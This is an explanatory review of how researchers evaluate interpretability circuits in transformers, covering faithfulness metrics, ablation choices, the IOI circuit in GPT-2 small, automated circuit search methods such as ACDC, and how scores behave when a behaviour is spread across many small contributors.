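# Circuit faithfulness, completeness and minimality when a behaviour is spread over many partial mechanisms

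## Circuits, ablation and behaviours with many contributors

Mechanistic interpretability tries to turn a trained network's computation into steps that people can follow. In this field, a circuit is a small part of a network that researchers claim carries out one particular behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right name. To test a circuit, researchers switch off parts of the network and measure how much of the behaviour survives. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) proposed three criteria for judging circuits in *Interpretability in the Wild*. A circuit is faithful if it performs the task about as well as the whole model, complete if it includes everything the model uses for the task, and minimal if it contains nothing irrelevant. They applied these criteria to a circuit of 26 parts in GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019.

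Some behaviours seem to draw on hundreds or thousands of parts rather than 26, each with a small effect. For these behaviours, it is much less clear what faithfulness, completeness and minimality measure.

### A transformer as a graph

Nearly all the models in this literature are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each one by a vector, a list of numbers. Each layer then adds its output to that vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total the residual stream. Two kinds of component add to it. Attention heads move information from one token's position to another's, while MLP (multi-layer perceptron, or feed-forward) layers work on each position separately. After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream at the final position by one more matrix to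 get a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts these logits into probabilities for the next token.

Since all outputs go into one sum, each component receives the output of every earlier one. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, write this out as

yᵢ = fᵢ(y₀ + y₁ + … + yᵢ₋₁)

where yᵢ is the output of component i, fᵢ the function it computes and y₀ the initial vector. Each term inside the bracket is an edge, the connection by which one component's output reaches another's input. The rewriting changes nothing about what the model computes, but it allows finer experiments: a researcher can replace y₃ in the input of component 7 and leave it alone everywhere else. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, plus 12 MLP layers. Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, puts the number of edges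 between them at roughly 32,000, counting three separate inputs for every head.

The sum continues one level further down. An MLP layer consists of neurons, and leaving out constant terms its output is

MLP(x) = φ(x·k₁)v₁ + φ(x·k₂)v₂ + …

with one term per neuron. Neuron i has a fixed input vector kᵢ and a fixed output vector vᵢ; the better the incoming stream x matches kᵢ, the more of vᵢ the neuron typically adds to the stream (φ is a simple non-linear function). There are a great many of these terms. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (2022) gives the example of a model with ten layers of 3,000 neurons, so 30,000 terms for each token, of which only a few have high weights.

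A transformer can be represented by different graphs, depending on whether researchers choose layers, heads, neurons or learned features (directions in the activations that a separately trained network identifies) as the units. Any of these counts as a component here if researchers can switch it off individually.

### One behaviour and a pair of prompts

The standard test case is indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", the model should continue with "Mary". The usual measure is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", which equals the logarithm of the ratio between their softmax probabilities. Wang and colleagues found an average logit difference of 3.56 for GPT-2 small over 100,000 such prompts, which makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The measure doesn't depend on the logits of other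 tokens, so a damaged model that ranked "the" far above both names could still score as well as the original. Some researchers therefore prefer the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the whole output distribution with the original one.

An experiment also needs a corrupted prompt, a near copy of the clean one that lacks whatever the behaviour depends on. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, pair the sentence about John and Mary with "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". The corrupted prompt has the same grammar, but it repeats no name, so it doesn't determine a correct answer.

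A circuit's complement is everything in the network outside the circuit. To see what the circuit can do by itself, researchers run the model on the clean prompt and ablate the complement by overwriting its activations with values that carry no information about this prompt. They can choose from several kinds of replacement value, and each removes something different from the output of, for example, a head in the complement that carries the name "Mary" at the last position.

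- **Zero ablation** replaces the output with zeros. The name goes, and so does anything the head adds on every prompt whatever its content. That second loss can do damage of its own, since later components may rely on the head's average output as a constant offset. Wang and colleagues found the results noisy in practice.
- **Mean ablation** replaces the output with its average over many prompts. What varies across those prompts disappears (which name it is) and what they share remains (that there is a name here, and the grammar of the sentence). Much depends on the prompts in the average. Every IOI prompt repeats a name, so an average over IOI prompts would preserve the fact of the repetition, which is exactly what the task turns on. Wang and colleagues averaged over prompts with three different names instead.
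- **Resample ablation** inserts the value that the same head had on the corrupted prompt. This removes the difference between the two prompts and keeps whatever they have in common. The inserted value is one that the model does produce on a real input, which an average or a zero may not be. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, credit that argument to Chan and colleagues (2022); their own reason for preferring resampling is that more interpretability projects had used it. Resampling does bring in content of its own: the head may now carry "Nora".

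With resampling, the choice of corrupted prompt determines what the experiment can find. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) describe the options for IOI in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. If the corrupted sentence keeps John and Mary but has Mary buy the flowers, both prompts still repeat a name, and the ablation removes only the information about which of the two is the indirect object. If a third person buys them, the corrupted prompt no longer repeats a name. A component that only detects that the next word should be a name looks irrelevant in both experiments, because its output hardly changes. Miller and colleagues showed that such choices can considerably change the scores for the same circuit.

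### The IOI circuit

Wang and colleagues describe a circuit of 26 attention heads in seven groups. In the example sentence, duplicate token heads act at the second "John", where they attend to the first one and record that the name has occurred before. Induction heads produce the same signal using information from previous token heads, which copy information about each token to the position after it. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) carry the signal to the end of the sentence, where it reduces the name mover heads' attention to "John". The name movers therefore attend mostly to "Mary" and copy that name to the output. Negative name movers instead lower the score of the name they attend to, while backup name movers take over the copying if the regular ones are off.

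This list doesn't include MLP layers because Wang and colleagues left them all switched on. When they knocked out every MLP layer after the first, GPT-2 small could no longer do the task. The field's standard example of a small circuit is therefore small only in its number of attention heads, and it runs with all the MLP layers intact.

### How researchers search for circuits

Wang and colleagues found their circuit largely by hand, working back from the output. Most of the searching is now automated, and *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) sorts the automated methods into greedy search, linear estimation and trained masks.

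The best-known greedy search is ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), from Conmy and colleagues. It works backwards from the output to the input, resample-ablating one edge at a time, and permanently removes the edge if the KL divergence from the full model rises by less than a set threshold. On prompts like "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", where any number from 18 up is a sensible continuation, ACDC kept 68 of the 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small.

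Testing edges one at a time takes at least one model run per edge. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) introduced edge attribution patching, which estimates the effects of all edges at once. For each edge, it multiplies the change in the edge's value between the clean and corrupted prompts by the gradient of the metric with respect to that value. It then keeps the k edges with the largest results. These estimates are linear approximations and can be poor. On a task about Python docstrings, they correlated only weakly with the measured effects (R² = 0.27), although across tasks the method still recovered circuits previously found by hand better than ACDC did.

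Trained masks turn the search into an optimisation problem. In the Edge Pruning method of Bhaskar and colleagues, every edge gets a weight between 0 and 1 that blends its clean value with its corrupted one. Gradient descent adjusts all the weights together to keep the output close to the full model's, while a penalty pushes most weights towards 0. The method then sets each weight to either 0 or 1.

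Each of these methods has a setting that controls the size of the circuit: the threshold in ACDC, k in edge attribution patching, and the sparsity target in Edge Pruning. The methods are still in regular use. For instance, *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) applies a refinement of edge attribution patching to models with three to four billion parameters.

### Three ways in which a behaviour can be spread out

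"Spread over many partial mechanisms" covers three different situations. Parts may make small contributions that add up; they may be able to replace each other; or they may work only together. Chen and colleagues describe these as ADDER, OR and AND gates. Suppose that n parts (at least two) produce a behaviour with a score of 1, and that the score is 0 when all of them are off. Single interventions then give very different readings:

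| How the parts combine | Score with one part off, the rest on | Score with one part on, the rest off |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions add up, all of equal size (ADDER) | 1 − 1/n | 1/n |
| Any one part is enough (OR) | 1 | 1 |
| All parts are needed (AND) | 0 | 0 |

We would expect the parts' effects to add, because the architecture is built on sums. With a thousand equal parts, though, either experiment changes the score by only a thousandth, which is easy to lose in noise or below a threshold. The addition is also exact only in the residual stream. Components' direct effects on the logits add, apart from a final rescaling step, but their indirect effects pass through non-linear functions in later components, where two small inputs can together have an effect that neither has alone.

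In the OR case, switching off one part at a time reveals none of the parts, even when the behaviour depends entirely on them. Starting from the corrupted run and restoring one part at a time to its clean value reveals all of them.

Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the AND case with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". One head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron there raises the logit of "Prize" if it receives both words. Corrupting either word makes the completion fail, but restoring only one of them in a corrupted run has no effect. Gradient estimates can undervalue components that depend on each other in this way. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025) gives the S-inhibition heads of the IOI circuit as an example of cooperating components that may get low attribution scores, and sets its first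 cut-off loosely enough to keep them.

Real networks mix the three, and ablation can make one look like another. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which substitutes compensated for about 70 per cent of the loss when researchers ablated a component. Ablation then shows only 30 per cent of the component's normal contribution, so a component that contributes a lot but has a partial substitute looks the same as one that contributes less and has no substitute.

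Circuit evaluation has a mixed record even on behaviours that researchers took to be compact. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes that many published circuits fail strict tests of whether they are sufficient and necessary. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) finds that, of two circuits of equal size from the same search method, the worse one can get the higher faithfulness score. Spread-out behaviours add a different difficulty. If a thousand equal contributions add up to the behaviour, no circuit of a hundred parts can recover more than a tenth of it. Such a circuit would usually be judged bad, even though it may be the best one of its size. This raises the question of whether faithfulness, completeness and minimality still mean for such a behaviour what they meant for a circuit of 26 attention heads.

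## Faithfulness: how much of the behaviour a circuit recovers

Researchers use several formulas to compare a circuit, with the rest of the model ablated, to the full model. These formulas can give different scores for the same circuit, and some of the differences grow with the number of contributors.

### The main formulas

Wang and colleagues write F(C) for the logit difference of a circuit C, averaged over IOI prompts, and F(M) for that of the full model. Their measure of faithfulness is the gap

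|F(M) − F(C)|

which is 0 for a perfect circuit. For the circuit of 26 heads the gap is 0.46. As F(M) is 3.56, the circuit reaches 87 per cent of the model's performance.

The gap alone doesn't show whether a circuit is too weak or too strong, and its size means little to someone who doesn't know F(M). Logit difference recovered deals with both problems by dividing one average by the other:

F(C) / F(M) × 100%

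A negative value means that the circuit scores the wrong name higher than the right one, and a value above 100 per cent means that it scores the right name higher by a larger margin than the full model does.

This ratio treats a logit difference of zero as no performance, which makes sense only if the model has no preference between the two answers once everything is ablated. That is roughly true of IOI. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) change the second "John" to a third name, which leaves "John" and "Mary" about equally probable. It isn't true of their gender-bias task. GPT-2 small tends to complete "The nurse said that" with "she", but the corrupted prompt has "man" instead of "nurse", so the fully ablated model prefers "he". Suppose the logit difference is 3 for the full model and −3 for the ablated one. A circuit with a logit difference of 0 is halfway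 between them, but its logit difference recovered is 0 per cent.

The normalised form measures this distance:

(m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m is the researchers' chosen metric and ∅ is the empty circuit, meaning the model with everything ablated. The recovered fraction is 0 for the empty circuit and 1 for the full model. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) uses this measure with mean ablation, so its empty circuit still has information about the task in general, but none about the particular prompt. Hanna and colleagues use corrupted prompts, so their empty circuit gives the model's output on the corrupted prompt. A recovered fraction of 0.8 is therefore 80 per cent of the way from a score that depends on the ablation to the full model's score. The layer at which measurement starts can vary too. *Sparse Feature Circuits* measures faithfulness only from layer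 2 onwards, because components in the earliest layers typically respond to specific tokens, and the test prompts contained different tokens from the prompts used to find the circuit.

KL divergence, unlike any formula based on the logit difference, takes in the whole vocabulary. For a prompt x it is

KL(x) = Σ p(t) · log( p(t) / q(t) )

where the sum runs over all tokens t, p is the full model's output distribution and q the circuit's. It is 0 if the two are identical and has no upper limit. Khadka turns it into a score between the empty circuit and the full model, 1 − KL/KL_cut, where KL_cut is the divergence with every edge cut. KL divergence ignores the direction of an error: a circuit that does the task better than the model scores no better than one that does it worse. It also counts changes that have nothing to do with the task, such as a shift in probability between "the" and "his".

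Conmy and colleagues nevertheless found KL divergence the least flawed of the metrics they tried for ACDC. When they ran an early version of ACDC on logit difference, the subgraph's logit difference ranged from 1.5 to 5.0 within one run. They also tried making the search match the full model's logit difference, but this was unstable. When the subgraph's logit difference is above the target, removing a helpful edge brings it closer, so the search discards edges it would have kept if the difference were below the target. The result therefore depends on the order in which the search tests the edges.

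Accuracy is the share of prompts on which the circuit gives the right answer, and it ignores how clearly the right answer wins. GPT-2 small scores "Mary" above "John" on 99.3 per cent of IOI prompts. A circuit that preferred the right name by a logit difference of 0.1 on every prompt would get 100 per cent, while recovering less than 3 per cent of the model's average logit difference. (Research on arithmetic uses a further variant, a normalised logit.)

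### Averages that hide disagreement

Even with one metric and one ablation, the score depends on how researchers average over prompts. Take three prompts with these logit differences:

| Prompt | Full model | Circuit | Circuit as share of full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 500% |
| Mean | 2.7 | 2.17 | 217% |

Dividing the circuit's mean value by the full model's gives 80 per cent, but calculating the share for each prompt and then averaging gives 217 per cent. Most of the 217 comes from prompt 3, although the circuit's error there is only 0.4, compared with 1 on each of the other prompts. The share for prompt 3 is large because the full model's value there is close to zero, and dividing by such a small number inflates any error.

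Wang and colleagues average over the prompts before dividing. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) does the same with the normalised form, taking a ratio of two expectations. This makes the score less sensitive to small denominators on individual prompts, but it lets errors in opposite directions cancel. If the circuit had a logit difference of 2.1 on prompt 3, its mean would be 2.7 and it would recover exactly 100 per cent, despite being wrong by 1, 1 and 2 on the three prompts.

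Something similar happens with the real IOI circuit. Miller and colleagues found substantially higher percentages when they calculated the percentage for each prompt and then averaged. The values for single prompts had an interquartile range (the span of the middle half of the data) of up to 50 per cent, and some outliers reached tens of thousands of per cent. The circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts. Miller and colleagues conclude that when a circuit has a good average and a large spread, very high scores are at least partly offsetting very low ones, and they ask researchers to report the worst case as well as the average.

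To look at the worst case directly, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, combined 1,000 clean prompts with 1,000 corrupted ones for each of three published circuits and computed the KL divergence for all million pairs:

| Circuit | Mean KL | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

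The greater-than circuit (for "The war lasted from 1517 to 15") performs best. Even in its ten worst cases, its most likely answer is the same as the model's. The worst IOI prompts often involve a romantic object, such as a kiss or a necklace, and uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suspect that parts outside the circuit become active only in such contexts. Seven of the ten worst docstring cases used the same corrupted prompt, which has a parameter called "file", and the circuit tended to predict "file" even though the clean prompt doesn't contain it.

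These figures come from a harsher test than the original one. In the usual IOI pairs, the clean and corrupted prompts differ only in the names, whereas here the place and the object could change as well. Still, the prompts are ordinary examples of the task. Checking the tail of the distribution takes relatively few samples. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculate that 1,049 independent samples are enough to put an upper bound on the 99th percentile with 95 per cent confidence, with the sample's 99.5th percentile as the bound.

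### Parts that work against the behaviour

Errors can also cancel within a single prompt. Suppose one part adds 6 to the logit difference and another subtracts 2, for a total of 4. A circuit that contains only the first part scores 6/4, or 150 per cent. Adding the missing part would lower its score to 100 per cent.

The negative name mover heads in the IOI circuit are parts of this kind. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads help the model hedge, which would avoid a large loss when it makes a mistake. Whether they belong in a circuit depends on what the circuit is for. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, points out that researchers have used "faithfulness" for two different aims. Some want the parts that help the model do the task, while others want every part with a measurable effect, including harmful ones. Many papers mix the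 two aims, for example by searching for parts with any effect and then treating a higher score as better.

*MIB* therefore uses two scores, each averaged over circuits of many sizes. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) averages the recovered fraction f, and higher is better. The integrated circuit–model distance (CMD) averages |1 − f|, so recovering 150 per cent is as bad as recovering 50 per cent, and a score of 0 is ideal. For CMD, researchers rank parts by the absolute size of their effect, as Hanna and colleagues also do. Ranking by the signed effect would give a better-performing circuit but would discard the suppressing parts.

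*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects that this can give a search method a lower score for being more accurate. In an invented example, six parts add 1 each and a seventh subtracts 2, again for a total of 4. A method that measures all seven correctly ranks the suppressing part first, so its one-part circuit scores −50 per cent. A method that misses the suppressing part starts with one of the others and scores 25 per cent. The objection is sound for small circuits, especially when many small parts contribute positively and a few large ones suppress the behaviour. It doesn't apply to a circuit large enough to include all seven parts, which scores 100 per cent under either ranking.

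Suppressing the rest of the model can also give an unimportant set of components a high faithfulness score. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) adapts models to languages with little training data. One of its experiments kept a selected set of attention heads and set all the others to zero. In Llama-3B, a comparison set labelled "Near-zero" had the highest faithfulness on several languages, ahead of the circuit. But removing that set from the full model did much less damage than removing the circuit. According to the paper, the high score can come from redundancy, or from the ablation switching off heads that normally interfere.

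### Why the number of contributors matters

Both kinds of cancellation get easier when there are more parts to leave out. Suppose the logit difference on each prompt is simply the sum of contributions from all parts. The circuit's error on that prompt is then the sum of the contributions it omits. Let each omitted contribution vary from prompt to prompt with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1, independently of the others. The circuit recovers 100 per cent on average, however many such parts it leaves out. Its typical error on a single prompt, though, grows with the square root of their number:

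standard deviation of the error = 0.1 × √n

With 26 omitted parts, the error is about 0.5. With 1,000, it is about 3.2, nearly as large as GPT-2 small's average logit difference on IOI. Real contributions aren't independent, so the error could grow faster or slower than this, but you couldn't detect it from the average in either case.

The omitted parts needn't each have a mean effect of zero, because their effects can cancel. A circuit that leaves out 500 parts contributing +0.01 each and 500 contributing −0.01 each still has a perfect average score. If a few large parts carry the behaviour, few combinations cancel this way, and omitting any one of the large parts noticeably changes the score. With thousands of small parts, a great many combinations cancel, and a search that aims for a score of 100 per cent can end up omitting any of them.

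Small denominators also cause more trouble. A logit difference of 0.1 may be the sum of positive contributions totalling 10 and negative ones totalling −9.9. A circuit that misses 5 per cent of the positive contributions but keeps all the negative ones has a logit difference of −0.4, which gives a score of −400 per cent on that prompt.

An average recovered fraction near 1 is weaker evidence of faithfulness for a behaviour with many contributors than for one with few. KL divergence and the average absolute error per prompt are better measures because errors on different prompts can't cancel. The absolute error in the logit difference can still miss errors that cancel within a prompt. For example, a circuit that leaves out one part worth +2 and another worth −2 still has exactly the right logit difference.

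### How the ablation changes the score

Miller and colleagues break an ablation down into six choices. Two well-known papers made them as follows:

| Choice | Options | Wang and colleagues | Conmy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granularity | layers, heads, neurons, learned features | heads | heads and MLP layers |
| Type of component | nodes, edges, whole paths | nodes | edges |
| Replacement value | zero, mean, resample, noise | mean | resample |
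| Token positions | all, or specific ones | specific | all |
| Direction | destroy or restore the clean signal | destroy | destroy |
| Set | the circuit or its complement | complement | complement |

Ablating a node ablates a component's output everywhere, not just along one edge. Restoring the circuit's clean values in a corrupted run is a less strict test than ablating everything outside the circuit in a clean run, because the restored signal can travel through edges outside the circuit. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier papers on circuits and found that no two made the same six choices.

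They then varied the choices for the IOI circuit. The original 87 per cent came from mean ablation of nodes, with the circuit's heads active only at the token positions that Wang and colleagues specified. Ablating edges instead gave substantially higher scores, with a median well over 100 per cent at those positions. This is awkward because the circuit is described as edges at specific positions, so this test matches the original claim most closely. Ablating at every position consistently lowered the scores.

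Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, although the difference was statistically significant only for nodes. The circuit scored higher on "When John and Mary went to the store, John" than on "When Mary and John went to the store, John", which differ only in the order of the names. Scores also rose with the number of prompts Miller and colleagues used to compute the mean.

Hanna and colleagues had expected mean ablation and resampling to give similar results. Results for two other circuits also suggest that they don't. For the docstring circuit, which belongs to a four-layer model without MLP layers, edge ablation gave much better scores with means than with resampling. The difference was very large for a circuit that recalls whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball in Pythia 2.8B, a larger language model. Mean ablation of the whole model reduced its accuracy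 to chance, about 33 per cent. Resampling gave 0 per cent, both for the fully ablated model and for the circuit, because the corrupted prompt always named an athlete from a different sport and so supplied a wrong answer. As Miller and colleagues acknowledge, this doesn't refute the original work on recalling athletes' sports, which aimed to locate where the model recalls the fact and never claimed to give a full circuit.

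Resampling is sometimes the easier test. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* treats the resampling score as an upper bound on what a circuit can do by itself. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that good scores were much easier to get with resampling than with mean ablation, but that the resulting circuits were unsatisfying, so it uses mean ablation. A plausible explanation is that resampling keeps the content the two prompts share, which helps the circuit, though it also adds content from the corrupted prompt, which can compete with the right answer. Which effect is larger will depend on the pair of prompts.

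### Is the ablation part of the task?

Miller and colleagues draw the general conclusion from these results that "the task cannot be separated from the ablation methodology." They support it with a model whose correct circuit is known in advance because it was built with Tracr, a tool that compiles a short program into the weights of a tiny transformer. The program, X-Proportion, outputs at each position the share of the tokens so far that are "x". The transformer has two layers with one head each, and an edge runs from the input straight to the head in the second layer. The model uses only the position of each token from this edge.

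Positions are the same in every prompt, so resampling an edge that carries position information doesn't change the output, and the edge isn't in the circuit. Setting the edge to zero removes that information and makes the output wrong, so the edge is in the circuit, even though the program is the same. Conmy and colleagues searched with resample ablation but took the zero-ablation circuit as the correct answer, and the three search methods they tested seemed to make mistakes. Miller and colleagues adapted two of the methods to work on edges and used the resample-ablation circuit as the correct answer. All three methods then recovered it perfectly, both for X-Proportion and for a second program that reverses a sequence.

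On this view, IOI is more than one task. Researchers should use zero ablation if they want their circuit to include the mechanism that decides a name comes next, and mean ablation if they want only the choice between the names once that is decided. Mueller and colleagues largely agree, and add that the metric also defines the task. If the corrupted prompt replaces a name with a random one, for example, the task becomes choosing the right name over a random name.

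The argument fully accounts for the Tracr case, but for only some of the IOI results. The two name orders belong to one task under any ordinary description, and both were tested with the same ablation. Averaging over more prompts makes the replacement value a better estimate of the same mean, and it's hard to see how that could change the task. Results also varied between single prompts when the ablation was held fixed. The IOI results that the argument doesn't explain look more like ordinary measurement error, or real gaps in the circuit. Miller and colleagues also say that researchers should test a circuit made of edges by ablating edges, so at least one of the six choices has a right answer.

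More recent evidence also points to a factor other than a change of task. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) trains models further so that a behaviour runs through fewer edges, and finds the circuits with resample ablation. After the same switch to mean ablation on the same docstring task, 512-edge circuits had an accuracy of 0.00 in Llama-3.2-3B and 0.92 in Llama-3.2-1B. The paper suggests that circuits become more sensitive to the replacement value when more of the edges are ablated. In models without the extra training, the circuits that withstood other replacement values generally kept most of the graph.

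This may be because each replacement slightly disturbs later components, and the disturbances add up. If so, faithfulness is harder to measure for spread-out behaviours, since testing any circuit small enough to study would require ablating nearly the whole network. A low score could then reflect the missing contributions, the accumulated disturbance or both.

### Reporting and comparing scores since 2024

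Later papers have mostly accepted the warning from Miller and colleagues and tried to work around it, some by repeating their experiments with other replacement values. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses zero ablation and repeats its main experiments with means. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tests its method for finding backup heads on IOI with zeros, means, resampled values and random noise. The method's score, roughly the chance that it ranks a true backup head above some other head, stays between 0.941 and 0.974 across the four. Ablating heads one at a time gives a less stable ranking, with scores between 0.603 and 0.753. A result can therefore be robust to the replacement value, but researchers have to check this in each case.

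The alternative is to choose one convention and keep to it. *Circuit Condensation* uses the same ablation throughout its comparisons and doesn't claim that its circuits would work with all other activity set to zero. Mueller and colleagues fix the corrupted partner of every prompt in their benchmark, so that they can compare all methods on the same test.

A common test makes scores comparable, but it favours methods whose search matches the test. *MIB* ran edge attribution patching with three replacement values: corrupted prompts, means, and "optimal" constants trained to do as little harm as possible. The evaluation always used corrupted prompts. For IOI in GPT-2 small, the search with corrupted prompts had a CMD of 0.03, compared with 0.29 for means, 0.30 for optimal constants and 0.75 for random circuits. Mueller and colleagues expected this because the search and the evaluation used the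 same replacement values.

They also trained a model to contain a known IOI circuit, so they could check directly how well each search ranked the true edges above the others. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the search with corrupted prompts scored 0.73, slightly below the searches with means (0.78) and optimal constants (0.77). The difference is small and comes from a single model, but the search with corrupted prompts had a large advantage in faithfulness on GPT-2 small and showed no such advantage when compared against the true circuit.

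## How the score grows with circuit size, and what a cut-off selects

The recovered fraction usually rises as a circuit keeps more of the network, and it is 1 by definition for the whole network. To compare circuits, researchers can set a cut-off, such as 85 per cent, and find the smallest circuit that reaches it, or they can plot a size curve, which shows the recovered fraction for each number of parts kept. The shape of the curve depends on how evenly the parts share the behaviour. Most cut-offs in use come from models and tasks in which a few parts produced most of the behaviour.

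### An additive model with 400 parts

This section uses an illustrative model with invented numbers. Suppose that 400 parts produce a logit difference of 4 and that their contributions simply add up. Suppose also that researchers know every contribution exactly, add parts to the circuit from largest to smallest, and can ablate the rest without side effects. No search could do better.

The parts might share the 4 in several ways. In the concentrated case, five parts contribute 0.72 each and the other 395 share the remaining 0.4. In the equal case, every part contributes 0.01. In the long-tailed case, contributions are proportional to 1/rank. The largest part contributes 0.61, the second-largest contributes half as much, and the tenth-largest a tenth as much.

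| | Concentrated | Long-tailed | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovered by 5 parts | 90% | 35% | 1.25% |
| Recovered by 20 parts (5% of all parts) | 90% | 55% | 5% |
| Parts needed for 50% | 3 | 15 | 200 |
| Parts needed for 80% | 5 | 108 | 320 |
| Parts needed for 85% | 5 | 149 | 340 |
| Parts needed for 90% | 5 | 208 | 360 |

The concentrated curve rises steeply and then bends sharply at five parts. Any cut-off between 73 and 90 per cent selects the same circuit. The equal curve is a straight line, so recovering 90 per cent of the behaviour, for example, requires keeping 90 per cent of the parts.

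In the long-tailed case, a circuit of n parts recovers

(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n) / 6.57

where 6.57 is the same sum taken up to 400. This sum grows roughly like the logarithm of n, so each doubling of the circuit adds about 10.5 percentage points, except for the very smallest circuits. That is why moving the cut-off from 80 to 90 per cent nearly doubles the circuit, from 108 parts to 208. The 109th part isn't a different kind of part from the 108th, and it contributes almost exactly as much. A researcher who reports "a circuit of 108 parts" has mostly reported the choice of 80 per cent.

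### Why accuracy rises before the logit difference

Accuracy ignores how clearly the right answer wins, so on a spread-out behaviour it can rise long before the recovered fraction does. Take the equal case again, but let each part's contribution vary from prompt to prompt, independently of the others, with a mean of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.02. For a circuit of n parts, the logit difference then has

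mean = 0.01 × n
standard deviation = 0.02 × √n

The circuit gives the right answer whenever its logit difference is above zero. How often that happens depends on the mean divided by the standard deviation, which is √n / 2 for a circuit of n parts. If the logit difference is roughly normally distributed, the circuit is right on 95 per cent of prompts when this ratio is 1.645, which takes 11 parts. The mean logit difference of an 11-part circuit is 0.11, less than 3 per cent of the full 4.

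A single part gives the right answer on 69 per cent of prompts, and four parts together do so on 84 per cent. A few parts can be enough to favour the right answer even when they supply only a small share of the full model's margin for it.

Eleven parts out of 400 is a best case, because it assumes that ablating the other 389 only removes their contributions. If the ablation also adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to the logit difference, the circuit needs 88 parts to be right on 95 per cent of prompts. Those 88 parts recover 22 per cent of the logit difference, which is still well below any usual cut-off for the recovered fraction.

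The result also depends on the contributions being independent. If they all rose and fell together across prompts, the standard deviation would grow as fast as the mean, and accuracy would stay at 69 per cent at every size, including that of the full model. So if a model does a task reliably through many small contributions, they must be at least partly independent, and accuracy will rise early.

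### ACDC's threshold

ACDC's threshold τ limits how much the KL divergence may rise when the search removes a single edge, but nothing limits the total rise across all removals.

This matters a great deal when contributions are small. The following figures assume that each part of the additive model is an edge, that it contributes the same amount on every prompt, and that only the two names have any probability. In the equal case, removing one part can never raise the KL divergence by more than about 0.0048. Conmy and colleagues used thresholds of 0.0575 and 0.00398 for two of their IOI circuits. With the first, the search would remove all 400 parts and lose the entire behaviour, although no single removal would look important. With the second, it would stop at 34 parts, which recover 8.5 per cent. In the concentrated case, the first threshold would leave three of the large parts, which recover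 54 per cent, and the second would leave five, which recover 90 per cent.

The real IOI searches gave a similar choice between a small circuit and a much larger one. At a cut-off of 0.0575, ACDC found nine heads, all of them among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had described. At 0.00398, it kept 443 of 32,923 edges. These included the negative name movers, which the smaller circuit lacked, but also many heads that Wang and colleagues hadn't described. Conmy and colleagues call these additional heads extraneous. They may be, but some could be real contributors whose effects were too small to find by hand. A comparison with the published circuit can't distinguish between these possibilities.

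### What ACDC's validation shows about the threshold

Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC by treating published circuits as correct. They varied τ and plotted the share of correct edges that the search kept against the share of incorrect edges it kept. The area under this curve is 1 for a search that ranks every correct edge above every incorrect one, and 0.5 for guessing. With KL divergence and corrupted prompts, ACDC scored 0.98 on the docstring task, 0.87 on IOI and 0.85 on greater-than.

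These are good scores, but they summarise all the thresholds together, so they don't justify choosing any particular one. Conmy and colleagues also point out that the published circuits are imperfect reference answers, since they probably contain unnecessary edges and lack some important ones. In their reconstruction, the IOI circuit has 1,041 edges and a logit difference of 3.24, which is 79 per cent of the full model's 4.11 on the same prompts. The field's standard circuit would therefore fail a cut-off of 85 per cent.

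The docstring task shows how far apart the two standards can be:

| | Edges | KL divergence | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 1,377 | 0 | 0.48 |
| Published circuit | 37 | 1.1 | −1.6 |
| ACDC, τ = 0.095 | 34 | 1.2 | −1.7 |
| ACDC, τ = 0.005 | 258 | 0.33 | 0.58 |

With τ at 0.095, ACDC produced a circuit very similar to the published one, and it favours wrong answers slightly more strongly than the published one does. ACDC came close to the full model's logit difference only with a threshold 19 times lower and more than seven times as many edges. Tuning τ to match the known circuit would therefore give a much higher value than tuning it to match the model's behaviour.

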